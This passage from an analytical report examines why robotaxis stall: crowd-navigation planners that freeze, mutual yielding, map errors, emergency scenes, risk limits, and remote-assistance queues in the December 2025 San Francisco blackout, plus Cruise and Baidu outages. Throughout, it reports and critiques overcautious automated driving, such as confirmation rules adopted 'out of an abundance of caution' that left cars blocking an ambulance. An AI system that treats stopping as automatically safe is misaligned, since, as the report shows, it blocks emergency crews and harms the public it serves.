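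In the street example, take *α* as 0.99 and *k* as 1 metre, and suppose the car is to pass with its centre 1.5 metres from the left kerb. If the nearer walker keeps her line, she is half a metre from the car's centre and the factor is about 0.13. If she moves a metre to the right, the distance is 1.5 metres and the factor rises to 0.68. However, her own forecast makes the sidestep less likely than walking straight on. With a spread of 1 metre, it gives the sidestep 0.61 times the weight of her original line. Multiplying 0.68 by 0.61 gives 0.41, about three times the 0.13 for the near-collision if she keeps her line. The model therefore predicts that she will step aside, which leaves the 3 metres the car needs.

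Trautman rejects the simpler assumption that people always get out of the way, because a robot that expects to control the crowd would be obnoxious and potentially dangerous. In the joint model, if the walker hasn't seen the car and keeps coming, each new observation lowers the estimated probability that she will sidestep, and the planner searches for another way around her.

He tested the idea over 488 runs in a busy dining hall at Caltech. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as his best version. That version did about as well as human remote operators in crowds of nearly one person per square metre. In one run, a robot whose planner didn't account for people making room hit a wall while avoiding them. The overcautious planner was therefore less safe as well as slower, at least for a small robot at walking pace. A car is much heavier and can't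 squeeze past people in the same way.

Predicting everyone's movements jointly also takes a lot of computation. *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory* (Trautman and Patel, 2020) gives an example in which each person can move in one of eight directions at every time step. Three people over ten steps then have 8³⁰ (about 10²⁷) possible joint futures, compared with about 3 billion in total if each person is predicted separately. Practical planners can search only a tiny fraction of these joint futures, and if they miss the ones in which somebody steps aside, the robot may still freeze.

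Trautman and Patel also found the opposite failure. One of their own planners had no collisions in a standard crowd simulator, and a rival planner trained by trial and error had none in its developers' study, but each was unsafe in 17% of runs on recordings of real pedestrians. They attribute the difference to simulated people who give way too easily. The recordings may exaggerate the danger, because recorded people can't react to a robot that wasn't there. Still, a developer who relies on a simulator where people give way too easily could fix freezing by making the robot push through crowds.

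*Frozone* avoids the problem without assuming cooperation. It identifies the pedestrians who could box the robot in and steers away before that happens. A robotaxi could do the same by choosing another street, but it may have nowhere else to go once it is in a lane with traffic behind it.

These robots froze even though they had no passengers or taxi permit to lose and nobody programmed them with lawsuits in mind, so a stall doesn't require the threat of blame. People still influenced the robots' caution, since someone had to choose the penalty for a collision and a university board reviewed the dining-hall experiments. But changing the penalty wouldn't help in the example with two walkers. If the walkers' paths are fixed, every way forward hits someone, and no sensible limit on risk would let the car proceed.

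The inference from dining halls to robotaxis is less certain. Trautman and Patel report that models of interaction were common in crowd-navigation research by 2017, so the 2010 mistake of leaving them out entirely probably doesn't explain why a taxi stalls in 2026. More likely, the taxi has a model of how people respond that works on ordinary streets but fails in scenes the developer has little data on.

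### When each side waits for the other

Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026) describes a research project led by Barry Brown. He explains that drivers speed up or slow down to show other people what they are about to do, and that computers struggle with this kind of exchange.

Brown had earlier studied the problem with Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen in *The Halting Problem* (2023). According to the University of Copenhagen (2023), they analysed 18 hours of footage of self-driving cars from 70 YouTube videos, examining individual sequences closely instead of counting events across the set. The Conversation's *Driverless cars stopping dead seems to be a default setting* describes their concern that the cars tend to stop in the middle of the road as soon as they perceive a problem. The footage is good evidence of how a halt unfolds and how other drivers respond.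 It can't show how often halts happen, because people tend to upload the interesting drives and the software has since changed.

Mutual yielding, in which each side waits for the other, can happen even when neither has a fault. Suppose two cars reach a junction together, and each has a 50% chance of starting in any given second. If both start, both brake and try again. Each second, there is a 50% chance that exactly one starts, so the standoff lasts about two seconds on average. If caution cuts each car's chance of starting to 1% a second, the average rises to about 50 seconds.

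A standoff with a human driver is shorter because the human eventually goes, but another car then takes the human's place, so the robotaxi may be no better off. A planner that treats every approaching driver as likely to go will seldom have the car take its turn, and a robotaxi that never takes its turn crosses only when traffic thins out. The robotaxi could creep forward to signal that it is about to go, and the other driver's response would show whether they are yielding. If it stands still until it is sure, the other driver has no signal to respond to.

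This should be easier for two robotaxis from one fleet. Trautman cites work on groups of robots that all follow the same avoidance rule. Sharing a rule can guarantee that the robots never collide, and it makes them much more efficient. The robotaxis that blocked one another during the San Francisco blackout evidently had no rule that covered their situation.

### When the map and the street disagree

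A robotaxi that drives with a detailed map has a second source of uncertainty. The map may show an open lane where there are now cones, or a kerb that a road crew has since moved. If the planner relies on the map, the car may drive into a closed lane. If it relies on the sensors instead, the car may stop because the route it was following no longer exists.

Uncertainty in perception or planning may have stalled Waymo's cars in Culver City, near Los Angeles, in March 2026. FOX 11's *Rogue Waymo causing traffic jams in Culver City* reported that over several days the cars repeatedly got stuck while turning right at Washington and Robertson boulevards, and other drivers had to go round them. Some residents suspected that the junction's layout or recent changes to the road were to blame. FOX 11 could not establish the cause, and Waymo had not replied to its questions.

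Several stalls on the same turn suggest a fixed cause, such as a map error, an awkward kerb or poor mobile signal. Uncertainty caused by chance events, such as a passer-by in an odd costume, should strand cars in different places on different days. The repeated stalls also count against a simple version of the incentive explanation, because Waymo's fear of blame was presumably no greater at that corner than elsewhere. However, a stricter limit on risk could still have made the cars more sensitive to whatever was unusual about the corner.

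Robotaxis have also made the opposite error, driving on when they should not. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports a recall of more than 4,400 Waymo cars after some drove into closed freeway lanes at least eight times between 1 October and 6 November 2026. Waymo then updated the software to keep its cars out of closed lanes, but a few days later three more entered lanes marked off with cones. A second recall dealt with junctions where people direct traffic by hand.

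A car that always relied on its sensors over its map would make fewer of these mistakes but might stop for every stray cone. Better information could reduce both errors. Tandon and colleagues point to a federal scheme for publishing roadworks in a form cars can read, but its coverage is limited because it depends on local agencies taking part. They add that public data on kerbs tends to be updated only once a quarter, which is too slow to show a trench dug that morning.

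### Causes assigned from the outside

The Tandon survey's incident table, published in June 2026, is the most direct attempt to identify which part of the software fails. It attributes six of its 11 incidents to planning, seven to control and five to perception. Seven incidents have two labels and are counted under both.

Tandon and colleagues took these cases, which they call a small sample, from news reports, a legislative hearing and documents from San Francisco, not from vehicle logs. Such sources can show that a car blocked a lane, but rarely whether it misread the scene, read it correctly and found no acceptable path, or lost contact with the people meant to help it.

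Some stalls are difficult to classify. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach neighbourhood and blocked its narrow streets. Tandon and colleagues class this as a control failure and recommend that disabled cars pull over before stopping. Pulling over would have helped, but so many cars stopping at once suggests a shared cause, perhaps a network fault, that has little to do with how any one of them steers. In another case, cars in Austin pulled over during severe weather, as their designers intended, but stopped in bad places and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. The survey labels this a planning failure.

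The table also mixes stalls with wrongful moves, such as driving through an emergency scene, and one entry concerns a food-delivery robot. It is useful as a list of possible failures, but its counts are not a good estimate of how often each part of the software causes a stall.

### Emergency scenes

Emergency scenes combine most of these difficulties. Police officers can overrule a traffic signal, send cars down the wrong side of the road or stop them halfway across a junction. People run, vehicles are parked at odd angles, and smoke may hide the whole scene.

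According to Tandon and colleagues, a robotaxi blocked an ambulance crew on its way to the Austin shooting, which killed three people and sent 14 to hospital, and first responders had to steer the car out of the way. The survey classifies this as a failure of perception and planning. That is plausible, but the public account doesn't establish whether the car failed to recognise the emergency or recognised it and stopped as a precaution.

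Recognition may be the easier part to improve. Tandon and colleagues describe a system that identified a traffic controller's gestures correctly almost 97% of the time, in about 0.6 seconds, but the test used a limited set of standard gestures in controlled conditions. Even at 97% accuracy, a car would read five gestures in a row correctly only about 86% of the time, if errors were independent. A planner that waits whenever a gesture is doubtful would often stop in front of an officer who was waving it on. Some deployed robotaxis do respond to police gestures, according to an independent review that the survey cites, but it isn't clear how well they cope with smoke, bad weather or a partly hidden officer.

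In NHTSA's July letter to developers, its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote that such scenes are "not rare or extreme 'edge cases'", rejecting the defence that they are too unusual to expect a car to handle (NHTSA, 2026). He also noted that human drivers who obstruct emergency crews face fines and even jail.

Morrison has a point that an event can be rare in the data from any one street but routine for the operator of a large fleet. An ordinary driver may seldom have to get round an active emergency scene, but with tens of thousands of trips a day in California, Waymo would meet several every day even if only one trip in 10,000 passed one. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) adds that, as the company spreads to more cities, its cars keep running into situations they have no script to handle.

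The letter's diagnosis of a "functional insufficiency" covers two different failures. A car that drives past flares into an accident scene has probably failed to recognize the scene. A car that detects flashing lights and stops across an ambulance's path may have recognized the situation correctly but been given the wrong response. Better perception would fix the first failure, but it might make cars block ambulances more often.

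The agency also did not publish an investigation to support its diagnosis. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* identified Waymo as the obvious target and noted that NHTSA had not opened the kind of safety inquiry it often opens for similar concerns. Axios expects companies will have to improve the technology or hire more remote staff who can move cars quickly. Hiring more staff would clear the road without improving the car's ability to interpret an emergency.

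### The risk limit is itself a choice

Whether the car stops depends on its risk limit as well as its uncertainty about the scene. In the right-turn example, creeping past the three people in jackets carried a risk of 3.3 in a million. The car waited because its limit was 2 in a million, the figure for an operator that counts only its own costs. If the limit had been 20 in a million, which suited the city as a whole in the earlier arithmetic, the same car with the same sensors and uncertainty would have crept round the corner.

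Better perception would also have got the car moving. If the system had been 99.9% sure that each person was a worker, creeping would have carried a risk of only about 0.3 in a million. Finding that the system was uncertain when it stalled therefore doesn't show that uncertainty was to blame.

Some scenes leave the developer less choice. If fog made each estimate ten times worse, creeping would carry a risk of 33 in a million, and the car would stop even under the city's risk limit. Two walkers with fixed paths block the street whatever the limit. The objection is strongest when doubt is moderate, because a person would edge forward and the car could too if its developer accepted a little more risk.

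The calculation also understates the risk of waiting, which it treated as close to zero. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a cyclist who entered a crosswalk against a red light, hit the side of a stopped Waymo and went to hospital with minor injuries. It isn't clear why the car had stopped, and the collision might not have happened had it kept moving. In Phoenix, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind after it braked and changed lanes for a dog. The same article asks whether the Waymo that struck a child in Santa Monica should have been more cautious near a school at drop-off time. These cases don't give a rate, but they show that a lower limit can replace one kind of crash with another. If waiting at the corner carried a 3 in a million chance of a rear-end collision, creeping round it would add almost nothing to the total risk.

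Developers also have to choose how far the planner's predictions may count on other people to make room. In Trautman's account, a planner that ignores cooperation gives everyone else priority, one that predicts people will get out of the way gives itself priority, and the joint model treats itself and others alike. A developer that expects to be blamed whenever a pedestrian fails to step aside has a reason to choose the first, and its cars would then freeze in crowds however good their sensors were. An engineer reading the logs would find that the planner had run out of safe paths, but might never see that concern about liability had helped to remove them.

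## Remote assistance as a bottleneck

A car can ask a person for help when it can't find a path within its risk limit, or when it has found one but a rule forbids taking it without approval. If the reply is quick and correct, drivers behind may never notice the pause. During the San Francisco blackout, many replies came too slowly for the pauses to go unnoticed.

### One request from start to finish

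Remote assistants work a little like the dispatchers who give truck drivers information about the road ahead. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) makes that comparison for the staff who support Aurora's driverless trucks. Seven companies, including Aurora, sent letters in early 2026 to Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts, who had asked how their remote staff work. Waymo's letter, by its head of operations, Ryan McNamara, gives the most detail on how staff handle a request for help.

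Waymo's system sends a request to a remote agent when a situation is ambiguous and more context might help. It may send one even when it "can confidently proceed", which McNamara calls a safety redundancy. Requests range from checking whether the cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Software passes each request to a free agent with the right certification. Agents answer one request, return to a shared pool and take the next, rather than watching particular cars. A separate team in the United States handles collisions, police and towing. Each request takes "a matter of seconds" on average to answer, including the time the agent spends looking at the scene.

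While the system waits for a remote agent to reply, it remains responsible for driving. It can brake for a pedestrian, and it keeps trying to resolve the request on its own. McNamara writes that the car resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent replies.

Robotaxis have stood still at junctions where the traffic lights were out. The likely explanation is that a car can move on from some remote assistance requests by itself, but has to wait for an agent when it requests confirmation at an unlit signal.

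The car can reject or postpone a suggestion. In one of Waymo's examples, the car held back from a suggested route because a cyclist was about to ride into it, then backed up and rejoined the road once the way was clear. Motional, another robotaxi developer, told Markey that its cars won't follow a suggested path if they detect an object in it. The car can check these suggestions with its sensors. It is harder for the car to reject an answer to a factual question, because it sends the question when its own interpretation of the scene is uncertain.

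When advice fails, Tesla's remote staff can, as a last resort, take over a car that is stationary or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour, which the company says saves waiting for a person to arrive. Waymo has a tool that can prompt a car stopped on a fast road to creep onto the shoulder at 2 miles an hour, but as of February 2026 the company had used it only in training.

Remote staff can also clear a lane after a crash. When a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, it stopped in the travel lane. An agent in Novi, Michigan, called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board.

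### Seventy people for 3,000 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. The figure counts only people on shift, so the company employs more than 70. Roughly half of the agents were in the Philippines and the rest were in Arizona and Michigan.

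Whether one agent for 43 cars is enough depends on how often the cars request help. If each request took 30 seconds and every car made one an hour, 3,000 cars would generate 25 hours of work each hour, and 70 agents would be busy about a third of the time. At three requests per car each hour, the work would rise to 75 hours, and the agents would fall behind.

All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned refused to disclose how often remote assistants step in, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that the raw number of requests was not material to understanding how well its system drives. It said only that the rate per mile had fallen as its software improved. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles and taxis, replied that companies' figures weren't comparable and could mislead. Tesla did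 not address the question in its letter.

Motional came closest to showing whether better planning reduces the need for remote assistance. Unusual stationary obstacles caused about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 but only about 6% by early 2026, after the company improved how its cars change lanes and avoid obstacles. The drop is decent evidence that such improvements can remove one type of request. But Motional did not give the total number of interactions, so its remote staff may be no less busy than before.

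Markey's staff took the refusals as a sign that companies were hiding how much their cars depend on people. Waymo is right that a raw count of requests would mix cabin checks with blocked roads and include requests the car resolved itself. A more useful figure for stalls would be how often, and for how long, a car waits in a lane for an answer, but none of the seven letters includes that either.

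The companies were more open about latency, the time a message takes to travel between car and assistant. Waymo reported a median one-way latency of 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad. Nuro, which is developing self-driving systems for other companies' vehicles, reported 200 milliseconds, and May Mobility reported 100 to 140, with a worst case of 500. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, gave a worst case of 333 milliseconds. Motional's messages took 300 milliseconds to reach the assistant and 80 to come back. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

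The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey treats these differences as a safety risk and cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. It acknowledges that nobody has established how long a delay would be dangerous for remote assistance, where the car keeps control. San Francisco supervisor Bilal Mahmood raised a similar concern when he asked Waymo how it could justify relying on operators in the Philippines during an emergency.

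The distance to overseas agents probably had little to do with the stalls. By Waymo's figures, a message takes about half a second to travel to an overseas agent and back, a fifth of a second longer than the round trip to an American agent. A stoppage event lasts at least 120 seconds, so nearly all of the wait must come from something other than transmission, unless the link fails altogether, which is a separate problem.

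### The blackout of 20 December 2025

A fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. Waymo says they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals over the day, and it reported no notable trouble at them in the first few hours. So the cars could generally recognise a dead signal and get across. Trouble at the junctions began around 5 pm, when confirmation requests rose well above their usual level.

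San Francisco's account comes mainly from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency departments. The two accounts are consistent in places, but the problem the city describes starts earlier.

| Time | Waymo's account | SFMTA's account |
|---|---|---|
| From noon | Some signals go dark, but cars cross them without notable trouble | |
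| 2:20 pm | | The first fire crew reaches the substation, finds a robotaxi blocking traffic and has to move it |
| About 3 pm | Cars start returning to the depot because the company's own sites have lost power | Dispatchers begin calling the company's hotline for emergency services |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests surge and replies slow down | |
| 5:14 pm | | An ambulance sets out, and a disabled robotaxi stops it on the way |
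| 5:32 pm | | Fire crews set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, where a robotaxi later blocks one of them |
| 5:55 pm | The company suspends its service | City staff call again about the car blocking the ambulance |
| 6 to 8 pm | | Reports of incidents reach their peak |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. A dispatcher trying to get Grant Avenue cleared was still on hold at 5:53 pm, 21 minutes after the city first messaged operators to avoid the area.

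Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, which the company called the peak outage period. That is nearly two stops per car. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, later wrote of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops, not cars. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. At least 63 stops ended in manual retrieval, though some of those cars were already parked out of the way. Waymo pointed out that not all the stops happened at dark signals. Even if they had, the cars would have crossed more than four signals for every long stop.

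The 96% figure doesn't show how long the cars were stopped. A car that blocked a junction for three minutes and one that blocked it for half an hour both count as having driven on. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled vehicles had obstructed traffic. It had earlier tried to keep the number of stoppages confidential. The Voice of San Francisco, citing the San Francisco Chronicle, reports that a judge in the state proceeding reprimanded Waymo for refusing to disclose that number, which the company then released.

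The city's count is much smaller. SFMTA found 42 separate reported incidents involving self-driving cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. About a quarter involved several cars. One resident told Fortune that five Waymos were crowding the junction outside his flat when he tried to leave for the airport. Seven of the 42 reports described Waymo cars blocking public transport, and one bus or tram lost 41 minutes. The agency believes the count is far too low, because its staff prioritised running the service over filling in reports. It also warns that the harm the robotaxis did is hard to separate from the effects of the power cut.

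Waymo told the March hearing that the surge in remote assistance requests had also slowed its answers to the hotline, which people used to report stuck cars. Between about 3 pm and 8 pm, city dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Meanwhile, the emergency number received 3,978 calls that day, up from the usual 2,785. The mayor eventually contacted the company himself.

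The companies and the city give different accounts of when the trouble started. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, told the hearing that problems with the robotaxis began almost immediately. Both accounts may be true, because Waymo was describing how its cars crossed dark signals, and the car at the substation may have stopped for another reason, such as the fire engines. If so, slow replies to confirmation requests don't explain every stall that day.

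The hotline had failed six months before the blackout, which Waymo described as a novel challenge for its fleet. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers called it five times over four hours without getting an effective response, and the company dealt with the problem only after a text message from the mayor. The blackout was certainly new to the cars, but the earlier failure suggests that Waymo was already short of people to answer emergency crews.

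### Why the queue failed so suddenly

Remote assistance can work well for months and then fail within an hour. Suppose 70 agents each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so that together they can clear 140 a minute. The numbers are illustrative because Waymo hasn't published its handling times or said how many agents were on duty that evening, and its agents also serve other cities.

At 130 requests a minute, the agents are busy about 93% of the time, but they keep up. The standard call-centre formula, which assumes that calls arrive at random and vary in length, gives an average wait of about three seconds.

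If 150 arrive each minute, the agents fall behind by 10 requests a minute. After half an hour, 300 requests are waiting, and a new one waits 300 ÷ 140 minutes, or a little over two. Any car that joins the queue then is about to have a stoppage event. Requests have risen by 15%, but the wait is about 40 times as long and still growing.

Waymo's ordinary planning may not account for this. McNamara writes that the company tracks requests by city, time of day and expected mileage to make sure it has enough staff. Such forecasts predict the total well when cars need help for unrelated reasons. If each of 829 cars has a 1 in 10 chance of asking for help in a given minute, the total will usually be between 66 and 100. But a blackout affects all the cars together. If it doubles each car's chance, the total rises to about 166, far above the range the company had staffed for.

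Delay can also make the queue worse. Stationary robotaxis hold up traffic and people drive round them at odd angles, so the cars behind meet more scenes they can't interpret, and the agents have harder images to judge. If an answer takes 40 seconds instead of 30, the same 70 agents can clear only 105 requests a minute and can no longer keep up with the 130 a minute they handled before.

The queue for remote assistance levels off once enough cars are stuck, because a car that is already waiting doesn't usually send new requests, and fewer cars are left to send them. The stuck cars can still block the street.

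When agents normally work near capacity, a backlog builds quickly and clears slowly. Suppose agents can handle 140 requests a minute, and requests drop from 150 back to 130 a minute once 300 are waiting. The backlog then shrinks by only 10 a minute, so it takes another half an hour to clear. In San Francisco, reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. A lingering backlog could explain that pattern, but so could delays in reporting or the hundreds of cars that still had to get back through streets without signals.

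Doubling the staff to 140 would have solved the problem in the illustration, but it would have meant paying many people to do very little on an ordinary day. There are cheaper remedies. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith suggested that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could cause "spiraling delays" beyond what a shortage of staff would produce. He was speculating before Waymo had published its explanation, but he had seen this weakness elsewhere in the industry.

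When agents take requests in order, a car in front of an ambulance waits more than two minutes if its request is the last of the 300. If the software puts that request first, an agent takes it in about half a second, because agents finish 140 requests a minute. Order also matters at a blocked junction. The fourth robotaxi in a line can't act on an answer until the first one moves, and by then the scene may have changed enough that it has to send another request.

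An operator can also reduce the number of cars. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, calls in more of them, shifts work between centres or makes fewer robotaxis available. Waymo did not stop taking new rides until 5:55 pm, almost an hour after requests surged. Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response programme, told the hearing that the company did not cancel trips at once because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. The company had also relied on the utility's estimates of when power would return, which were too optimistic.

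Phil Koopman, who argued for counting every robotaxi crash, told Fortune that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He said Waymo couldn't handle so many cars needing help at once and should have suspended service as soon as they had problems. The timeline supports his view that Waymo waited too long. An earlier suspension would have stopped new trips from adding to the queue, although cars already on the road would still have had to park or drive back to a depot. But Koopman understates the role of the software, which generated each car's request for help.

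### When the assistant is wrong

A remote assistant's prompt answer helps only if it is correct. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car came upon a school bus picking up children in Austin. The bus was facing the other way with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the robotaxi was the first vehicle to stop.

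The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the robotaxi drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally during the same stop, one of them following the robotaxi. Nobody crashed. The NTSB's account is preliminary, and the agency has not yet determined the probable cause.

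Markey's staff asked whether the agent had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. The licence question matters less because the agent wasn't one of Waymo's overseas staff. A slow connection seems unlikely to explain the error, since the bus was showing its signals both when the car stopped and when it drove past, and a picture a fraction of a second old should have shown them. The agent may have misread the picture or misunderstood the question they were asked, or the picture may have been poor.

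The case also shows the limits of the companies' assurance that their cars reject dangerous advice. The car presumably had enough evidence of a school bus to stop, but not enough to override a person who said there wasn't one with active signals. If its system had been confident enough to override that answer, it might not have needed to request assistance.

Waymo's earlier trouble with school buses had a different cause, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, a software release changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, some cars stopped for a school bus but then drove off because the software wrongly determined that they were blocking it. Waymo installed a fix in November 2025, two months before the agent's mistake in Austin.

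The fix may not have been enough. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that federal regulators opened a query into 2,895 Waymo cars on 9 November 2026, because most of the school-bus violations had happened after the company said it had updated the whole fleet. The query will look for the causes of the later incidents. The agent's answer accounts for one of them, but not necessarily the rest.

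Whether a car should ask a remote assistant for confirmation depends on what happens if it waits instead. Suppose cars stop correctly for 1,000 school buses and ask about each one. An assistant who is right 99% of the time will wave 10 of the cars past children. Cars that waited for the bus to fold its stop arms would pass none, and could usually leave within a few minutes. At a traffic signal that has lost power, waiting may not help, because the power could be off all night. Asking is therefore most useful where waiting won't resolve the stop, but a slow reply also blocks the road most in those places.

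Hurrying the assistants isn't an easy solution. According to McNamara, Waymo judges them on both correctness and handling time, and immediately withdraws their certification for a type of request if they make a mistake. These standards conflict during a surge, because an agent who double-checks is less likely to send a car past a school bus but makes every car in the queue wait longer. There's no evidence that the agent in Austin was rushed.

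### A rule from a smaller fleet

Three days after the blackout, Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. It said it was now adapting them to the size of its fleet. At the March hearing, Chinmay Jain, its director of product for driving behaviour, also spoke of the system's "cautious approach" to completely dark signals, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

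A rule that requires these checks can be sensible for a small fleet and become a bad one as the fleet grows. When a company has a few dozen cars, each check delays a car by a few seconds, and engineers learn from the answers. The company may also have little driving data to show that the car can be trusted at a dead signal. As the fleet grows, the cars cross more dead signals, so there is less reason to check. The checks could also do more harm, since a single power cut can now set off hundreds of requests.

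It also complicates the incentive explanation. Waymo may have kept the checks because nobody had reviewed an old rule that seemed to work, rather than from fear of blame or concern for safety. Still, a company that had to pay for blocked junctions would have had more reason to review the rule before the blackout, and Waymo had a warning about its capacity in June, when hotline calls failed.

Most of the changes Waymo described to the regulator reduce the number of requests cars send to remote staff. The company can now mark an area as blacked out, so its cars can attribute dark signals to the outage and cross with fewer requests. An alert warns staff when requests about dark signals spike, so they can act sooner. Waymo also told the city that it had trained more hotline staff and created a system for prioritizing problems. But SFCTA reports that Waymo would not say when it would have more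 capacity to respond.

Sending the cars information about the blackout is a sensible fix, and how stalls change afterward may help distinguish between the competing explanations. In the queue illustration, cutting requests from 150 to 130 a minute helps as much as hiring several more agents. But the fix is aimed at dark signals. An earthquake could block roads, bring down cables and send people into the street while the signals still worked, and the cars would then send the same agents different kinds of requests.

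The stalls at dark junctions required both the cautious rule and the shortage of staff, since removing either would have kept the pauses short. Better perception might also have reduced the number of requests for help, but the cars were already crossing most dark signals successfully, so permission to cross or a quick reply would have helped more than better sensors.

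## Lost connections and system faults

A slow data link adds less than a second to a robotaxi's wait for remote help, but if the link breaks, the car may have to wait until the outage ends. A fault in a company's central computers can cut off a hundred cars at once.

### What the link is for

A robotaxi's onboard computers interpret the scene, plan a path and work the brakes. At 30 miles an hour the car covers about 13 metres a second, so it can't rely on a distant server to detect a child stepping off the kerb. Its connection to the company carries less urgent traffic, such as new trips, map changes, requests for remote assistance and calls from passengers, and lets staff see where the car is. On 18 May 2022 Cruise lost touch with its entire fleet for 20 minutes. According to Jalopnik's *Cruise Server Crash Causes Self-Driving Car Blockades On San Francisco Streets*, staff could neither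 locate the cars nor talk to the people inside.

In principle, a robotaxi could finish many trips without a network connection. KTVU's *Outside Lands not to blame* (2023) reports that Cruise claimed this in 2023 and added that its cars would try to pull off the road if the network had problems. But a developer may not want a car to keep driving when nobody can recall it or hear a passenger call for help. Remotely supervised machines often rely on a heartbeat, a short signal that arrives every second or so. If the signal stops for too long, the machine goes into a safe state, which for a car could mean driving to the next free kerb or braking where it is.

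The effect of a lost connection depends on what the car is doing. During ordinary driving, such as through a tunnel, the car can usually continue until coverage returns, and its passengers may not notice. A car waiting for an answer from remote assistance has already stopped, and it stays there unless the scene clears or its software has a rule for missing replies. When a central service fails, cars can stop all over a city, including those with a strong mobile signal.

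A second mobile network protects against only some of these failures. If a car is out of reach of each network 1% of the time, and the gaps are unrelated, it loses both only 0.01% of the time. But a power cut can take down both networks' masts at once, and a second network doesn't help if the server they both connect to has crashed.

### Cruise in 2022 and 2023

In the clearest server failure, on 28 June 2022, nearly 60 Cruise cars were out of action across San Francisco over a 90-minute period after losing contact with a company server, according to internal messages seen by WIRED. As many as 20 of them jammed part of the city's downtown, and some had halted in crosswalks. DatacenterDynamics reports that staff had to retrieve each car by hand. It also quotes an anonymous letter in which an employee told the state's utilities regulator that Cruise lost contact with its driverless cars "with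 regularity". *When Self-Driving Cars Won't Drive* counts at least four such losses from May that year.

The cars were in different streets with different traffic around them, so no single scene could have confused them all. Cruise also named the server in its own messages, which makes this stronger evidence than a diagnosis from video. But the server failure doesn't explain why some cars ended up in crosswalks. Cruise later claimed that its cars would try to pull aside, which suggests that either it changed the design after 2022 or the manoeuvre didn't always work.

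It is harder to establish why about ten Cruise cars blocked the streets of North Beach on 11 August 2023. Several more stalled a few miles away near Golden Gate Park, where the Outside Lands music festival was under way. Fortune (2023) reports that a police officer drove one of the cars near the park out of the way but couldn't take control of the others.

Cruise first blamed the mobile network. Its government affairs manager told Aaron Peskin, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, that the Outside Lands festival had affected coverage and remote advisers' ability to route cars, according to The Truth About Cars' *San Francisco Traffic Stands Still After Cruise AVs Stall in North Beach*. The San Francisco Chronicle's *Cruise blames Outside Lands for driverless car traffic fiasco in San Francisco* (2023) reported that police backed this account.

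Cruise changed its explanation within days. It told KTVU that a pedestrian had deliberately interfered with one car, which stopped and waited for a remote adviser. More pedestrians then got in its way, and other Cruise cars queued behind it. The jam lasted about 15 minutes. Cruise still said that limited bandwidth had slowed its advisers' guidance to several cars, but it gave more detail about that problem when describing the crowds near the park.

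If the second version is right, the ten cars had no common fault, because one car stopped and the rest were stuck behind it. Tandon and colleagues describe them as stopping at the same time, which fits the first version better. The second version suits Cruise because it shifts some of the blame to a stranger. But Peskin fairly replied that, whatever had disabled the cars, Cruise had admitted that its remote staff couldn't reach them quickly enough to move them.

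### The Wuhan outage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, began stopping in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Police said more than 100 had halted because of a "system malfunction" and gave no details. Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* reports that some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with vehicles passing on both sides. Others sat inside for nearly two hours, according to local media cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Baidu had about 400 driverless cars in the city, according to 星岛头条's *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026), so roughly a quarter of them stopped.

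A coincidence on this scale is practically impossible. Suppose each of 400 cars had a 1 in 100 chance of getting stuck in a given hour, independently of the others. About four would be stuck in a typical hour, and the chance of 100 or more would be less than 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. The cars must have stopped for a shared reason. That reason could lie outside the company's systems, as when the San Francisco blackout put hundreds of cars in front of dark signals at the same time. But the ring road has no traffic lights, and the police blamed the system.

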